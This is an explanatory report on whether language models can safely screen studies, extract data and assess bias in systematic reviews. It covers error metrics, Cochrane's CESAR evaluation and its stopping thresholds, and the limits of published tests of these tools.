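# Can language models safely automate any part of a systematic review, or should they only highlight text for human reviewers?

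## What are the steps of a systematic review, and what can a machine's role in them be?

A systematic review finds, selects, appraises and combines all the research on one question, using a method that its authors fix in advance. Doctors, guideline panels and public agencies use reviews to decide which treatments to recommend. Reviews also inform drug licensing and insurance coverage, so Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) argue in *Starting a review* that reviews must withstand legal examination too. Their text opens the handbook of Cochrane, the international organisation that pioneered the method in health care.

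Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now sort papers, copy numbers from them and comment on their quality. Reviewers disagree about how much these programs should be allowed to decide without a human check, and the answer may well differ between steps of a review.

### From question to result

Cochrane's *Searching for studies* (2022), a set of training slides, divides a review into ten steps, from defining the question to updating the finished work. Suppose a team wants to know whether tolvarin, an invented tablet, prevents migraine. It first splits the question into four parts: a population (adults with migraine), an intervention (tolvarin), a comparison (placebo) and an outcome (migraine days per month). Then it writes inclusion criteria that limit the review to randomised trials with participants aged 18 or over and at least twelve weeks of treatment.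 The team publishes all of this in a protocol before it looks at the studies, because people who already know the results can unintentionally choose criteria that favour those results.

The next step is the search. A librarian writes a long, deliberately broad string of terms joined by AND and OR and runs it in several databases. The search might return 13,000 hits, of which software removes 3,000 as duplicates. The remaining 10,000 are the records, each one a title and abstract. Programs already help at this stage. *PARIS* (2026), which presents a system of language-model agents that carries out a review end to end, cites earlier work in which models drafted search strings and software matched duplicates across databases.

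Screening, the step of deciding which studies to include, takes two passes. The team first reads the 10,000 titles and abstracts and drops the records that plainly fail the criteria, keeping the doubtful ones, which leaves perhaps 400. It then obtains those papers in full, reads them against the same criteria and ends up with 50 eligible studies. The numbers fall in much the same way in real reviews. Harasgama (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, started from 11,226 database hits, had 7,841 left after removing duplicates, read 342 papers in full and kept 208.

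Data extraction means copying the facts and numbers the review needs from each included study. For tolvarin, the form would record who took part, what dose they took, how many people were in each group, and the average and spread of their migraine days. This can take more than copying. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) note in *Collecting data* that papers often omit the standard deviation, so extractors have to calculate it from a confidence interval or a P value, and that one trial may be reported in several papers that do not cite each other and sometimes conflict.

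The team also assesses the risk of bias in each study, meaning how far flaws in its design or conduct could have distorted its result. Cochrane's tool for randomised trials covers randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing outcome data, how investigators measured the outcome, and selective reporting. Cochrane requires reviewers to justify each judgement and to record its source, such as a quotation from the trial report.

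Finally, the team pools the results, usually as a weighted average in which more precise trials count for more. In the inverse-variance method, a trial's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, which measures the statistical uncertainty in its result. In one of the fifty trials, tolvarin prevented 1.2 more migraine days a month than placebo, with a standard error of 0.3. In another, it prevented 0.4 more days, with a standard error of 0.4. If the team pooled only these two trials, the weights would be 11.1 and 6.25, and the pooled benefit would be (11.1 × 1.2 + 6.25 × 0.4) / 17.35, or about 0.9 days. If the screeners had wrongly excluded the second trial, the result would be 1.2 days. If an extractor had copied the second trial's result with the wrong sign, an error Li and colleagues warn about, it would be 0.6 days.

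### Why two people do the same work

Much of this needs judgement. Two sensible people can disagree about whether a trial that enrolled patients from the age of 16 counts as a trial in adults. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* therefore requires at least two people to decide on eligibility independently, to make mistakes less likely and to keep one person's biases from shaping the selection. They must also settle beforehand how they will resolve disagreements. The same rule applies to assessing risk of bias and, under Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies*, to extracting outcome data. For descriptive details of a study, a second extractor is only "highly desirable".

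Cochrane makes a surprising exception for the first pass through titles and abstracts, where it calls a second screener desirable but not mandatory. The reason is probably the volume of records rather than lower stakes, since a relevant study excluded at this stage is lost to the review just as it would be at a later one. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* reports that result from a randomised trial.

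It also matters whether the second person works independently. Li and colleagues cite a study in which two people who extracted data separately made fewer errors than one person whose work a second person then checked. They add that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely detect these errors later.

All this makes reviews slow and expensive. Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*, examined 195 completed reviews from a public register and estimated that a review takes an average of 67 weeks to finish and publish. Lau (2019), in *Systematic review automation thematic series*, put the cost of a US government review with five questions and about 10,000 records at more than $300,000. Faster screening will not remove all of the delay, because some of it is time at the journal. For reviews of animal studies, *How long does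 it take to complete and publish a systematic review* gives a median of 11.5 months from start to submission, against a planned 6.8, and 16.2 months to publication.

### Measuring a screener

Screeners can wrongly keep a record or wrongly exclude one, and wrong exclusions do more harm. If they keep an ineligible record, someone reads a paper unnecessarily. If they exclude an eligible study, which is called a false exclusion, the review usually loses it for good, because nobody rechecks the excluded records.

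Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be high even when a program misses every eligible study. Of the 10,000 tolvarin records, 50 are eligible, so a program that excludes everything is right 9,950 times and is 99.5% accurate. Measuring sensitivity and specificity separately makes the failure visible. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of eligible studies that a screener correctly keeps, which here is 0 out of 50. Specificity is the share of ineligible records that a screener correctly excludes, which here is 100%.

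A program that keeps 48 of the 50 eligible studies along with 1,000 ineligible records has a lower accuracy, 90%, but is far more useful. Its sensitivity is 96%, its specificity is just under 90%, and the team has 1,048 records to read instead of 10,000. Its precision, the share of kept records that are eligible, is only 4.6%. Researchers often combine precision (P) and sensitivity (S) into one score, F2 = 5PS / (4P + S), which favours sensitivity. This program scores only 0.19 because eligible studies are so rare.

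Another measure, work saved over sampling, is the share of reading avoided minus the share that reading a random sample would have avoided while finding the same proportion of eligible studies. Reading a random 96% of the records would also find about 96% of the eligible studies and would save 4% of the work, so the program's 89.5% becomes 85.5%. Only nine of the 222 studies of AI tools that Harasgama gathered reported this measure.

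Computing these figures requires knowing which 50 studies are eligible. Testers call that list the reference standard. O'Connor, Tsafnat and colleagues (2019), in *A question of trust*, compare this kind of testing to evaluating a diagnostic test, with human reviewers usually standing in for the gold standard.

### How programs learned to screen, and how language models do it

The older programs learned from examples. In the most common arrangement O'Connor and colleagues describe, reviewers label a batch of records as relevant or not, and the program uses those labels to sort the remaining records from most to least likely to be relevant. Reviewers still decide on every record, but they see the eligible ones sooner. This lets colleagues start the next step earlier but hardly reduces anyone's hours. Other classifiers do one fixed job across many reviews. For example, Cochrane has used machine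 learning to identify randomised trials since 2016.

A language model needs no labelled records from the current review. To screen an abstract, the team writes its inclusion criteria into a prompt (the text that instructs the model), adds the abstract, and asks for "include" or "exclude", and perhaps for the sentence that decided it. For data extraction, the prompt contains the paper and a list of fields, and the model returns a value for each field, ideally with the passage it came from. The team can switch the same model from screening to assessing risk of bias by changing only the prompt.

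That flexibility also makes the results depend on how the request is worded. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 openly available models on records from a real review that began with 42,981 records. It compared a generic request to classify the abstract, a request to judge it against the inclusion criteria, and a request that also required explicit reasoning about exclusion. Relative to the generic request, the version with inclusion criteria raised the F2 score by 17%, and the version with exclusion reasoning raised it by 28.8%. On full papers, smaller models and models that can take in only a short text at once often failed to give a plain yes or no, so the researchers used a second model to convert their answers to a yes or no. Worked examples helped more when each came with a quotation and a one-sentence reason from a researcher, which raised average F2 from 0.551 to 0.633.

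A classifier scores every record, and the team can choose any cutoff. A language model can return a quotation, which helps only if a reviewer looks it up. Its bare yes or no carries no score, so teams may ask it for a rating or count votes across several models. Companies can also change the models they host without notice, so Zabaleta and Lin used models whose exact version they could archive. Harasgama, who searched up to early 2025, found no study that compared classifiers with language models on the same task.

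### Five roles for the machine

Suppose one of the 10,000 abstracts describes a trial that randomly assigned 212 patients aged 16 to 65 to tolvarin or placebo for 12 weeks, and found that migraine days fell further with tolvarin. The protocol includes only adults. The full paper reports separate results for adults, so the trial is eligible, but nobody can tell this from the abstract, and the program rates the trial as probably ineligible. What happens next depends on the program's role. The table lists five possible roles, from the least machine decision-making to the most.

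| Role | What the program does with this abstract | How the review could lose the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | Marks "randomly assigned", "aged 16 to 65", "placebo" and "12 weeks", and offers no verdict | The human reviewers exclude it themselves |
| Suggesting an answer | Proposes "exclude: includes under-18s" and quotes the age range | A reviewer accepts the suggestion |
| One of two reviewers | Records "exclude", while a person who has not seen that verdict records their own | The person excludes it too, or the two disagree and the arbiter sides with the program |
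| Selective automation | Puts the chance of eligibility at 30%; the team lets it exclude alone only below 2%, so people decide | The program wrongly puts the chance below 2%, or the people exclude it |
| Full automation | Excludes it | Nothing more has to happen |

Highlighting is the oldest of these approaches in data extraction. Li and colleagues summarised the tools available before language models, most of which marked sentences that might contain the data and left a person to fill in the form.

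The same model output can serve as a suggested answer or as a second reviewer's verdict, depending on whether the human reviewer sees it before deciding. Evidence on independent extraction gives some reason to think this difference matters. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* tests the more independent arrangement, with Elicit (a research assistant built on language models) and ChatGPT each replacing one of the two human extractors.

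Selective automation depends on its threshold, which is hard to check when eligible studies are rare. A random sample of 400 tolvarin records would contain about two eligible ones, far too few to show that the program almost never discards eligible records. Teams can also adopt selective automation without calling it that. If they read a reordered list from the top and stop when the eligible studies seem to have run out, the program has in effect excluded everything below that point. According to *PARIS*, when to stop is still a central question.

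O'Connor and colleagues offer a coarser scale with four levels: tools that manage files, tools that reorder the work, tools that do a task under human supervision, and tools that do a task without people. They argue for moving up the scale on economic grounds, because they think the real savings come only when a program makes some decisions independently.

A tool's sophistication doesn't show which role it plays either. Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *PRISMA-LLM*, a proposal for how reviews should report their use of AI, point out that a technically simple tool matters a great deal if it excludes records by itself, whereas an elaborate system that only helps with drafting may barely affect the evidence. They also distinguish between a tool being useful and being adequate for delegation. Among 118 papers whose verdict on a language model was purely positive, 52% still reported that it fell short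 of the reliability or performance its intended job required. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) cites an evaluation of full-paper screening in which a customised version of ChatGPT was reliable enough to assist a reviewer but not to work alone.

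## How many errors are too many?

Human reviewers also miss eligible studies and copy numbers incorrectly, so a program does not have to be perfect to be an improvement. How good it has to be depends on how often people make these mistakes and how the mistakes affect the finished review.

### What people get wrong

The 13% figure for a single screener comes from an unusually large experiment. For *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues drew 2,000 abstracts at random from two published reviews, one on a drug topic and one on public health, and used the reviews' decisions as the reference standard. They recruited 280 people through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform for sorting research records, trained them, and randomly assigned each to 100 abstracts on one of the topics. The participants made 24,942 decisions, about 12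 per abstract, so the result does not depend on the skill of one or two people.

Single screeners had a sensitivity of 86.6% (95% confidence interval 80.6% to 91.2%). Pairs reached 97.5% (95.1% to 98.8%), which is where the figure of about 3% missed comes from. Pairs also kept more ineligible records, so specificity fell from 79.2% to 68.7%, as one would expect if a record survives whenever either person keeps it. If the two people's mistakes were unrelated, though, specificity should have fallen further, to about 63%. Some abstracts seem to mislead most readers, and a second screener helps less with those.

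At these rates, one person screening the 10,000 tolvarin records would miss about seven of the 50 eligible trials, and two people would miss about one. The second screener would also let through roughly 1,040 more ineligible records, although the two would remove many of them through discussion.

Other measurements of human performance are lower. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), which presents a system called otto-SR, reports that its human comparison group, also working in pairs, had a sensitivity of only 81.7% and a data extraction accuracy of 79.7%. So whether a tool with 90% sensitivity is much better or much worse than two human screeners depends on which study's human figure is used.

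*Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites methodological research suggesting that about 15% of items contain errors in data extraction. Most are minor, such as rounding mistakes, but some are more consequential. A raw error rate is hard to interpret because a slightly wrong average age and a swapped treatment group each count as one error, but only the swap could reverse a finding.

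### What an error does to the result

Many people would accept an AI error that didn't change a review's conclusions. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner points out that nobody has yet measured how often AI errors leave conclusions unchanged. Zaror, Rada and Brignardello-Petersen made an early attempt in *Impact of the use of artificial intelligence on conclusions of systematic reviews*, comparing pooled estimates from AI-assisted screening with those from the traditional approach. Both approaches found only a few studies for each outcome, so the comparison showed little.

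The effect of missing trials depends on their results as well as their number. Suppose the 50 tolvarin trials all carry equal weight and together show a benefit of 0.9 migraine days a month. If a program loses five of them at random, the estimate will stay close to 0.9 and its standard error will grow by about 5%, which few readers would notice. But suppose the five lost trials all found no benefit, while the other 45 averaged 1.0. The review would then report 1.0, overstating the effect by about a tenth, and nothing in the remaining data would reveal the problem. This could happen if abstracts of trials with disappointing results tended to omit migraine days and the program excluded abstracts that did not mention them.

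The effect of missing a trial also depends on the outcome. If only three of the 50 trials recorded liver damage, a program with 98% sensitivity could miss one of those three. The estimate of benefit would barely change, but the evidence on a serious harm would shrink by about a third.

Extraction errors can do more harm than a lost study, because the wrong number stays in the calculation. A standard error is much smaller than a standard deviation, and papers often report one where the extraction form asks for the other. In the earlier example, two trials found benefits of 1.2 and 0.4 days, and the correct pooled result was about 0.9. If the trial with the smaller benefit had 100 patients per group and an extractor entered its standard errors as standard deviations, the software would make the trial's standard error ten times too small and its weight a hundred times too large. The pooled result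 would drop to about 0.4, because the trial with the larger benefit would have almost no weight.

Some of the abstracts that a model wrongly excludes would not have made it into the finished review anyway. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025), a set of recommendations for testing language models as screeners, describes an evaluation of ChatGPT-4 on two software engineering reviews. The model wrongly excluded 16 abstracts in one review and 35 in the other, but only two of the 16 papers and four of the 35 survived full-text screening. An error rate can therefore look much worse when measured against the abstracts that reviewers kept than against the studies in the finished review.

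### The price of a missed study

The extra work caused by a false inclusion is fairly easy to estimate. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* cites estimates of 0.9 minutes per reviewer to screen an abstract, 7 minutes to screen a full paper and 53 minutes to extract its data. If a screener wrongly keeps an abstract, each reviewer spends about seven minutes on the paper before discarding it. A false exclusion does far more harm, but that harm is much harder to quantify.

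Tests of language models often ignore this difference. Madeyski and colleagues reviewed 29 papers on screening with language models and found that 17 reported accuracy. In one of the tests they reanalysed, the model Gemma 7B had an accuracy of 96.17% but missed all 172 relevant papers. Only seven of the 29 papers gave the full counts of right and wrong decisions. Five claimed to measure workload savings, but none of these penalised missed studies.

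Their main proposal is to lead with what they call Lost Evidence, the share of eligible studies that the screener excludes. It equals 100% minus sensitivity, but it shows the loss directly. If the model fails to classify a record, they suggest counting it as kept, because in a real review a person would have to read it.

Lost Evidence cannot be the only measure, because a program that keeps every record loses no evidence but saves no work. Madeyski and colleagues therefore also weight each kind of mistake, by default counting one false exclusion as ten false inclusions. The table applies these weights to four models that screened 9,695 records for a software engineering review with 515 included studies. All four models are now old, but the differences between the measures do not depend on the models' age.

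| Model | Accuracy | Eligible studies lost | Ineligible records kept | Cost at ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 326 (63.3%) | 213 | 3,473 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 226 (43.9%) | 331 | 2,591 |
| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 30 (5.8%) | 1,743 | 2,043 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21.5% | 10 (1.9%) | 7,598 | 7,698 |

Choosing a model by accuracy would lead a team to the one that missed nearly two thirds of the evidence, while looking only at sensitivity would lead it to GPT-4.1 nano and leave it to read most of the records itself.

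For ranking models, the paper builds the price into an existing statistic, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how far a program's decisions agree with the correct ones. It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing scores about 0. Write TP for the eligible studies a program keeps, FN for those it excludes, FP for the ineligible records it keeps and TN for those it excludes. Then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

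The weighted version of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) multiplies true positives and false negatives by ten before the calculation. Two of the models in the paper have the same unweighted MCC of 0.29 on a review with 172 relevant papers. One found 47 of them and kept 82 ineligible records, while the other found 82 and kept 281 ineligible records. Weighting raises their scores to 0.40 and 0.48, so the model that found more relevant papers ranks higher. Across 22 software engineering reviews, the top-scoring model differed between the weighted and unweighted versions in 12.

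The weighted score still gives a lot of credit for correct exclusions, perhaps too much for medicine. When ChatGPT-4 screened one of the software engineering reviews, switching from a lenient cutoff to a strict one raised the weighted score from 0.20 to 0.33. The strict cutoff excluded 18 more ineligible papers, but it also missed 16 of the 64 relevant papers instead of 14. A guideline panel probably would not accept losing two more trials to avoid reading 18 papers.

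Madeyski and colleagues say they have no independent rationale for the ten-to-one ratio, and suggest that a review's sponsors or other stakeholders help set it. One of the evaluations they collected used thirty to one. At seven minutes a paper, ten to one equates missing an eligible study with 70 minutes of one reviewer's time, which seems very little for a trial that may have taken years. Review teams already act as if a missed study mattered much more. In the tolvarin example, adding a second human screener recovers between five and six trials and lets through about 1,040 extra ineligible records. That is about 190 false inclusions for each recovered trial, before any discussion reduces the number. At 190 to one, GPT-4o would still be the best of the four models in the table, and GPT-4.1 nano would overtake it at about 290 to one.

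### Cochrane's test inside real reviews

Error rates from old, finished reviews show little about how a tool performs when a working team uses it. Cochrane is trying to measure that with CESAR, a study within a review, meaning that researchers test a method inside real reviews while teams are carrying them out. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) published the protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*. They plan to follow about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews through abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction.

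CESAR's design follows the platform trials that doctors used to test Covid-19 treatments. In these trials, several treatments share one control group, and the organisers can drop a failing treatment or add a new one without starting again. CESAR's control is the conventional method, in which two trained people do each task independently. The researchers compare it with semi-automated and fully automated versions of each task. They assign the AI tools to reviews by block randomisation, which keeps the groups similar in size.

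Cochrane received 48 submissions from developers and chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with five more in reserve. The criteria included data protection, technical feasibility and fit with RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), the main review organisations' joint guidance, which sorts uses of AI into categories from acceptable to unacceptable. Laser AI scored 6 out of 10 for fit with RAISE, lower than four tools that Cochrane did not select, so other criteria also affected the choice. Cochrane paid both developers a contribution for taking part and says their selection is not an endorsement.

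In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a set of slides from April 2026, Gartlehner describes a team's plan to measure each tool's accuracy, the time from the start of a task to a verified output, and users' ratings. Because a language model can give different answers to the same request, the team will run each fully automated task ten times within one day and compare the sensitivity of the runs. It will also grade errors by severity. A major error could lead to wrong conclusions if uncorrected. A moderate error may affect how people interpret the data but does not lead to a wrong conclusion, and an inconsequential difference most likely affects neither. The team will then trace how errors change the pooled results and the ratings of how certain the evidence is, which Gartlehner describes as the first attempt to quantify those effects.

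The study is limited by its convenience sample of reviews, and the team describes its statistical analysis as exploratory. According to the slides, RTI International, one of Gartlehner's two institutions, has held equity in Nested Knowledge since 2024, though he has no personal stake in either tool. An update may add only a handful of new studies, which would leave few chances to catch a tool missing one.

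*What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) gives two thresholds for each measure, and Cochrane will stop using a tool that crosses either one.

| Measure | Stop if the observed figure is | Stop if the most optimistic end of its 95% interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
| Specificity, full papers only | below 50% | below 60% |
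| Data extraction sensitivity | below 92% | below 97% |
| Share of major extraction errors | above 3% | above 2% |
| Usability score | below 57 | below 75 |

The most optimistic end of the interval for sensitivity is its upper limit. For major errors it should be the lower limit, since fewer errors are better, but Flemyng's table labels the whole column "upper limit". If the upper limit had to be at or below 2%, a tool would need to extract about 183 items without a major error to stay in the study. If only the lower limit had to meet that 2% threshold, a tool with three major errors in 100 items would stay in.

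The thresholds come largely from a survey of what people expect of AI, rather than from evidence about how much error a review can tolerate. According to Gartlehner's slides, the lower and higher boundaries are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the answers. So three quarters of respondents expected a screening sensitivity above 80%, and a quarter expected more than 95%. In April the slides gave boundaries of 90% and 98% for extraction sensitivity, which had become 92% and 97% by June. The second limit for major errors fell from 2.5% to 2% over the same period.

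No results are available yet to compare with these thresholds. Cochrane began by piloting the protocol with two author teams and aimed for interim analyses in mid-2026. In a report on its methods work dated 16 September, Cochrane (2026) said it expected findings later in the year.

### What it takes to pass, and what it takes to prove

Suppose a tool in CESAR finds 45 of the 50 tolvarin trials. Its observed sensitivity is 90%, well above 80%. With only 50 trials, its 95% interval is wide, from 78.6% to 95.7% by Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions. The top of the interval is above 95%, so the tool passes that test too and stays in the study. If it had found 44 trials, the top would be 94.4% and Cochrane would drop it. That outcome depends on the formula, because the exact method puts the top at 95.5% for 44 trials and would let the tool continue.

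Small samples make the interval test easier to pass. A tool that found 450 of 500 eligible studies would have the same 90% sensitivity, but the upper limit of its interval would be 92.3% and it would fail. A tool that found 18 of 20 would pass, although the data would be compatible with a true sensitivity of 70%.

Cochrane's rules would also exclude a single human screener. In Gartlehner's trial, the upper end of the confidence interval for one person was 91.2%, below the required 95%. A pair of screeners would pass, and so would the tool that found 45 of 50 eligible studies. That tool missed 10% of the eligible studies, four times the share that the pairs missed.

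Showing that a tool's sensitivity is above 95% is much harder. A tool whose true sensitivity is exactly 95% has a 0.95ⁿ chance of finding all *n* eligible studies, which is 5.1% for 58 studies and 4.8% for 59. So a tool that misses nothing must be tested on at least 59 eligible studies before anyone can say with 95% confidence that its sensitivity exceeds 95%. A tool that misses one study must be tested on at least 93, and a tool that misses two must be tested on at least 124.

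The tolvarin review is too small to provide that evidence. It has only 50 eligible trials, and finding all of them would show only that sensitivity is above about 94%. A random sample of records would not help either, because it would need about 11,800 records to contain 59 eligible studies, and the review has only 10,000. A team would have to combine evidence from several reviews.

Even 59 is probably too few. The calculation treats each study as an independent test, and Madeyski and colleagues advise against confidence intervals that assume this because the abstracts in a review are unlikely to be independent. A tool that misreads one trial with an unusual design will probably misread similar trials. They recommend drawing many smaller samples from the validation records and checking how much the results vary. They add that once people have labelled every record in a review, that review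 has no sampling error. An interval then makes sense only as an estimate of how the tool would do on other reviews, which may differ in ways that no formula captures.

CESAR's stopping rules remove only tools that are clearly failing, so a tool whose performance is uncertain can pass them without being proved safe to work alone. A rule for trusting a tool would have to use the lower end of the interval. Madeyski and colleagues suggest a rule of this kind, in which a team sets its limit in advance and uses a tool only if the lower end of the interval is above it. With their example limit of 80% sensitivity, the tool that found 45 of 50 would fail because its interval starts at 78.6%, even though it passes both of Cochrane's sensitivity tests.

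Cochrane does not claim to have settled this question. Flemyng writes that there is "currently no agreement on what constitutes 'good enough'" for AI tools, either in how well they should perform or in how confident reviewers should be of that performance. In *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (2025), written for Cochrane and three other review organisations, Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues leave much of the judgement to review authors, who should consider who will use the review and how much error its conclusions can tolerate. They give the example of a rapid review, which is faster and less thorough, and in which one person often screens the abstracts alone. An AI tool added as a second reviewer might recover some of the 13% that a single screener misses, even if it would be a poor replacement for one of two people. Flemyng advises teams that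 set their own thresholds to do so before they test the tool.

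## Which error rates are cited against full automation, and how far can they be trusted?

The broadest set of error rates comes from *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (2025), a systematic review of tests of language models. Clark, Barton and colleagues searched five databases on 17 January 2025 and found 19 peer-reviewed studies that compared a model with people on the same review task. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Bing AI and Perplexity. Most of the studies used an already published review as the human comparison, and some tested more than one task.

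| Task | Mistake | Range | Median | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Misses a relevant study | 68% to 96% | 91% | 3 |
| Screening | Excludes an eligible study | 1% to 83% | 28% | 7 on abstracts, 1 on full papers, 2 on both |
| Screening | Keeps an ineligible record | 0% to 29% | 10% | The same studies |
| Data extraction | Gives a wrong value, or fails to notice that one is missing | 4% to 31% | 14% | 5 |
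| Risk-of-bias assessment | Misjudges one area of possible bias | 10% to 56% | 27% | 3 |

Clark and colleagues concluded that the evidence so far does not justify using generative AI in a review "without human involvement or oversight". They advised against any use of the tools for searching, but thought the tools might help people with most other tasks. Three of the ten authors develop other automation tools for reviews, which could bias them in either direction.

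At the median rate, a model screening the 10,000 tolvarin records would miss 14 of the 50 eligible trials, twice as many as one human screener would miss at the rate in Gartlehner's trial. But the models' rates ranged from 1% to 83%, so the median is a poor guide to any particular tool. The median error rate of 27% for risk-of-bias assessment is even less useful, because it fits neither randomised trials, where the rates were 10% to 15%, nor observational studies, where researchers don't control who gets the treatment and the rates were 40% to 56%. In data extraction, the models did well on publication years, countries and participant numbers, but less well on outcomes and descriptions of treatments.

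For abstract screening, Clark and colleagues also give a single error rate, defined as wrong exclusions plus wrong inclusions, with a median of 34%. It seems to add two percentages that have different denominators, so it is easy to misread as the share of decisions that models got wrong. If the median rates in the table applied to the tolvarin review, the model would make 14 false exclusions and 995 false inclusions, which is about 10% of its decisions.

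### Why today's tools may do better

Clark and colleagues say their main limitation is how fast the field is changing. The studies they reviewed cover roughly the first two years after ChatGPT's release, when few people had much experience of writing prompts for this work. The SciLitBench tests showed that better wording alone can raise a model's screening score by more than a quarter. There were also very few studies for each task, and one tested full-paper screening on only 50 reports in each of three settings. Clark and colleagues left out preprints and studies that tested only part of a task, and they acknowledge that this may understate what the tools can do.

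The reference standard can also make a model look worse than it is. If the human reviewers overlooked an eligible study or copied a number wrongly, a model's correct answer counts as an error.

The age of the models tested is a weak reason to dismiss the cited error rates, at least for screening in software engineering. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, compared eight new models with seven older ones and found that the average Matthews correlation coefficient rose only from 0.347 to 0.365. Scores varied more between reviews than between models. The benchmark may be part of the problem, since some of the inclusion criteria can't be judged from a title and abstract, which limits how much a better model can improve on them. Results look different in other fields. Huotala and colleagues cite a 2026 test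 by Qiu and colleagues on health technology reviews that reached 100% sensitivity.

### Why the tests may flatter the tools

Clark and colleagues judged most of the 19 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias, and most of the flaws they describe would bias results in the models' favour. Many studies used a single review or whichever reviews were convenient. In others, researchers already knew the right answers or adjusted their prompts during the test to get the best performance.

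Suppose the tolvarin team tries six prompts on its 10,000 records, and the best one finds 48 of the 50 eligible trials. A reported sensitivity of 96% would be the best of six results, and that prompt may have done well because of quirks in these particular abstracts. To get a fair figure, the team would have to choose the prompt on one set of records, then test it once, unchanged, on records that played no part in the choice.

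The other kind of leakage comes from the model's training text, which may include the review that a researcher later uses as a test. A model trained on the finished tolvarin review has already processed its list of included trials and perhaps its tables of results. It might then give the right answer from memory, which would be no help with a new review.

It is hard to tell how much error rates are affected when models have already seen the test papers in training. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) tested data extraction by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 536 papers. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have seen some of these papers, and that nobody outside OpenAI can check. They doubt that memory explains much of the models' performance, partly because the models did worst on items that call for judgement, where memory would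 help least. But this is weak evidence, because the results would show the same pattern if memory had inflated the scores on simple factual items.

Testing on reviews published after a model's training only partly guards against the model having already seen the answers. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested LEADS, a model trained on data from more than 21,000 systematic reviews, on 31 held-out reviews published since the start of 2025. LEADS ranked 85% of the eligible studies among its top 50 records, and GPT-4o ranked 86%, so screening performance didn't collapse on new reviews. But a new review mostly includes older trials, and the model may have read those trials or an earlier review of the same question. Cochrane's CESAR study follows updates of existing reviews, so the evidence least affected by this problem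 will come from the newly added studies.

High accuracy can make a model look better than it is, even without leakage. The Gemma 7B result came from a benchmark by Delgado-Chaves and colleagues (2025), which tested 18 models on three reviews. Its abstract reports the number of correct classifications. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark and found that the model missed more than half of the relevant papers in 46 of the 54 combinations of model and review. The benchmark also dropped papers that a model failed to classify. Madeyski and colleagues recommend designs that guard against leakage and, where the data allow, a comparison with older machine-learning methods.

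No one can calculate how far these flaws offset the age of the models. Clark's medians are probably too high for a well-built tool in late 2026, but the newer tests often have the same weaknesses.

### What authors claim and what they check

*Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, a much larger audit by Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, shows how common those weaknesses are. They searched up to December 2025 and found 229 studies that tested models on 440 tasks. They counted 837 claims about the models and 693 caveats. The most common claim, made for 64.8% of tasks, was that the model outperformed whatever it was compared with. Researchers claimed that a model was ready for practical use in 47.5% of tasks, though nearly always with qualifications.

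Studies reported the safeguards much less often. For 99.8% of the 440 tasks, or all but one, they did not report locking the test set before working on the prompt. Some teams may have done so without mentioning it, but a reader can't tell which. On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies averaged 0.12 for describing their protocol and 0.30 for details of the model. Lai and colleagues nonetheless rated 60.6% of their assessments as low risk, so a study can do well on a standard quality checklist without showing that it locked its test set first.

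Reviews of this literature disagree about its quality. *Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Assisting Systematic Review Process*, by Rashid, Cheng and colleagues, searched up to March 2025, two months later than Clark, and included 30 studies. Both teams adapted the same quality tool, designed for studies of diagnostic tests. Rashid's team rated the screening studies as generally of high quality, while Clark's team saw mostly high or unclear risk. Rashid's team also thought the models extracted even complex information effectively, but Clark's team did not. Both advised against using the models for searching, and Rashid's team extended that advice to study selection because the results were inconsistent.

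Authors' own verdicts need similar care. In their PRISMA-LLM analysis of 888 papers, Zabaleta and Lin found unmet requirements in 52% of the purely positive papers on language models, 67% of those that were positive with reservations, and 79% of the mixed or negative ones. These figures are based on what authors wrote about their own systems, which nobody retested. Since 2023, 38.0% of papers on review software have reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of papers on language models. Some of that software may have been evaluated elsewhere, but a team choosing a product has less to go on than a team writing its own prompts.

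### Searching since the Clark review

The worst figure in Clark's table is that searches missed a median of 91% of studies, and it comes from only three studies. In one of them, the models designed searches in five to 57 minutes, compared with 644 minutes for people.

One of the three was a 2023 test in which ChatGPT wrote the search queries that a librarian would normally write. The same group has since repeated the test in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2025), using ten models, two collections of real reviews, and PubMed, the main free database of medical papers. The human-written queries found 84% of the relevant records in one collection and 72% in the other. Queries from the best model, OpenAI's o1, found 65% and 58%. That is far better than Clark's median, but for tolvarin it would mean finding about 33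 of 50 trials where the human query found 42.

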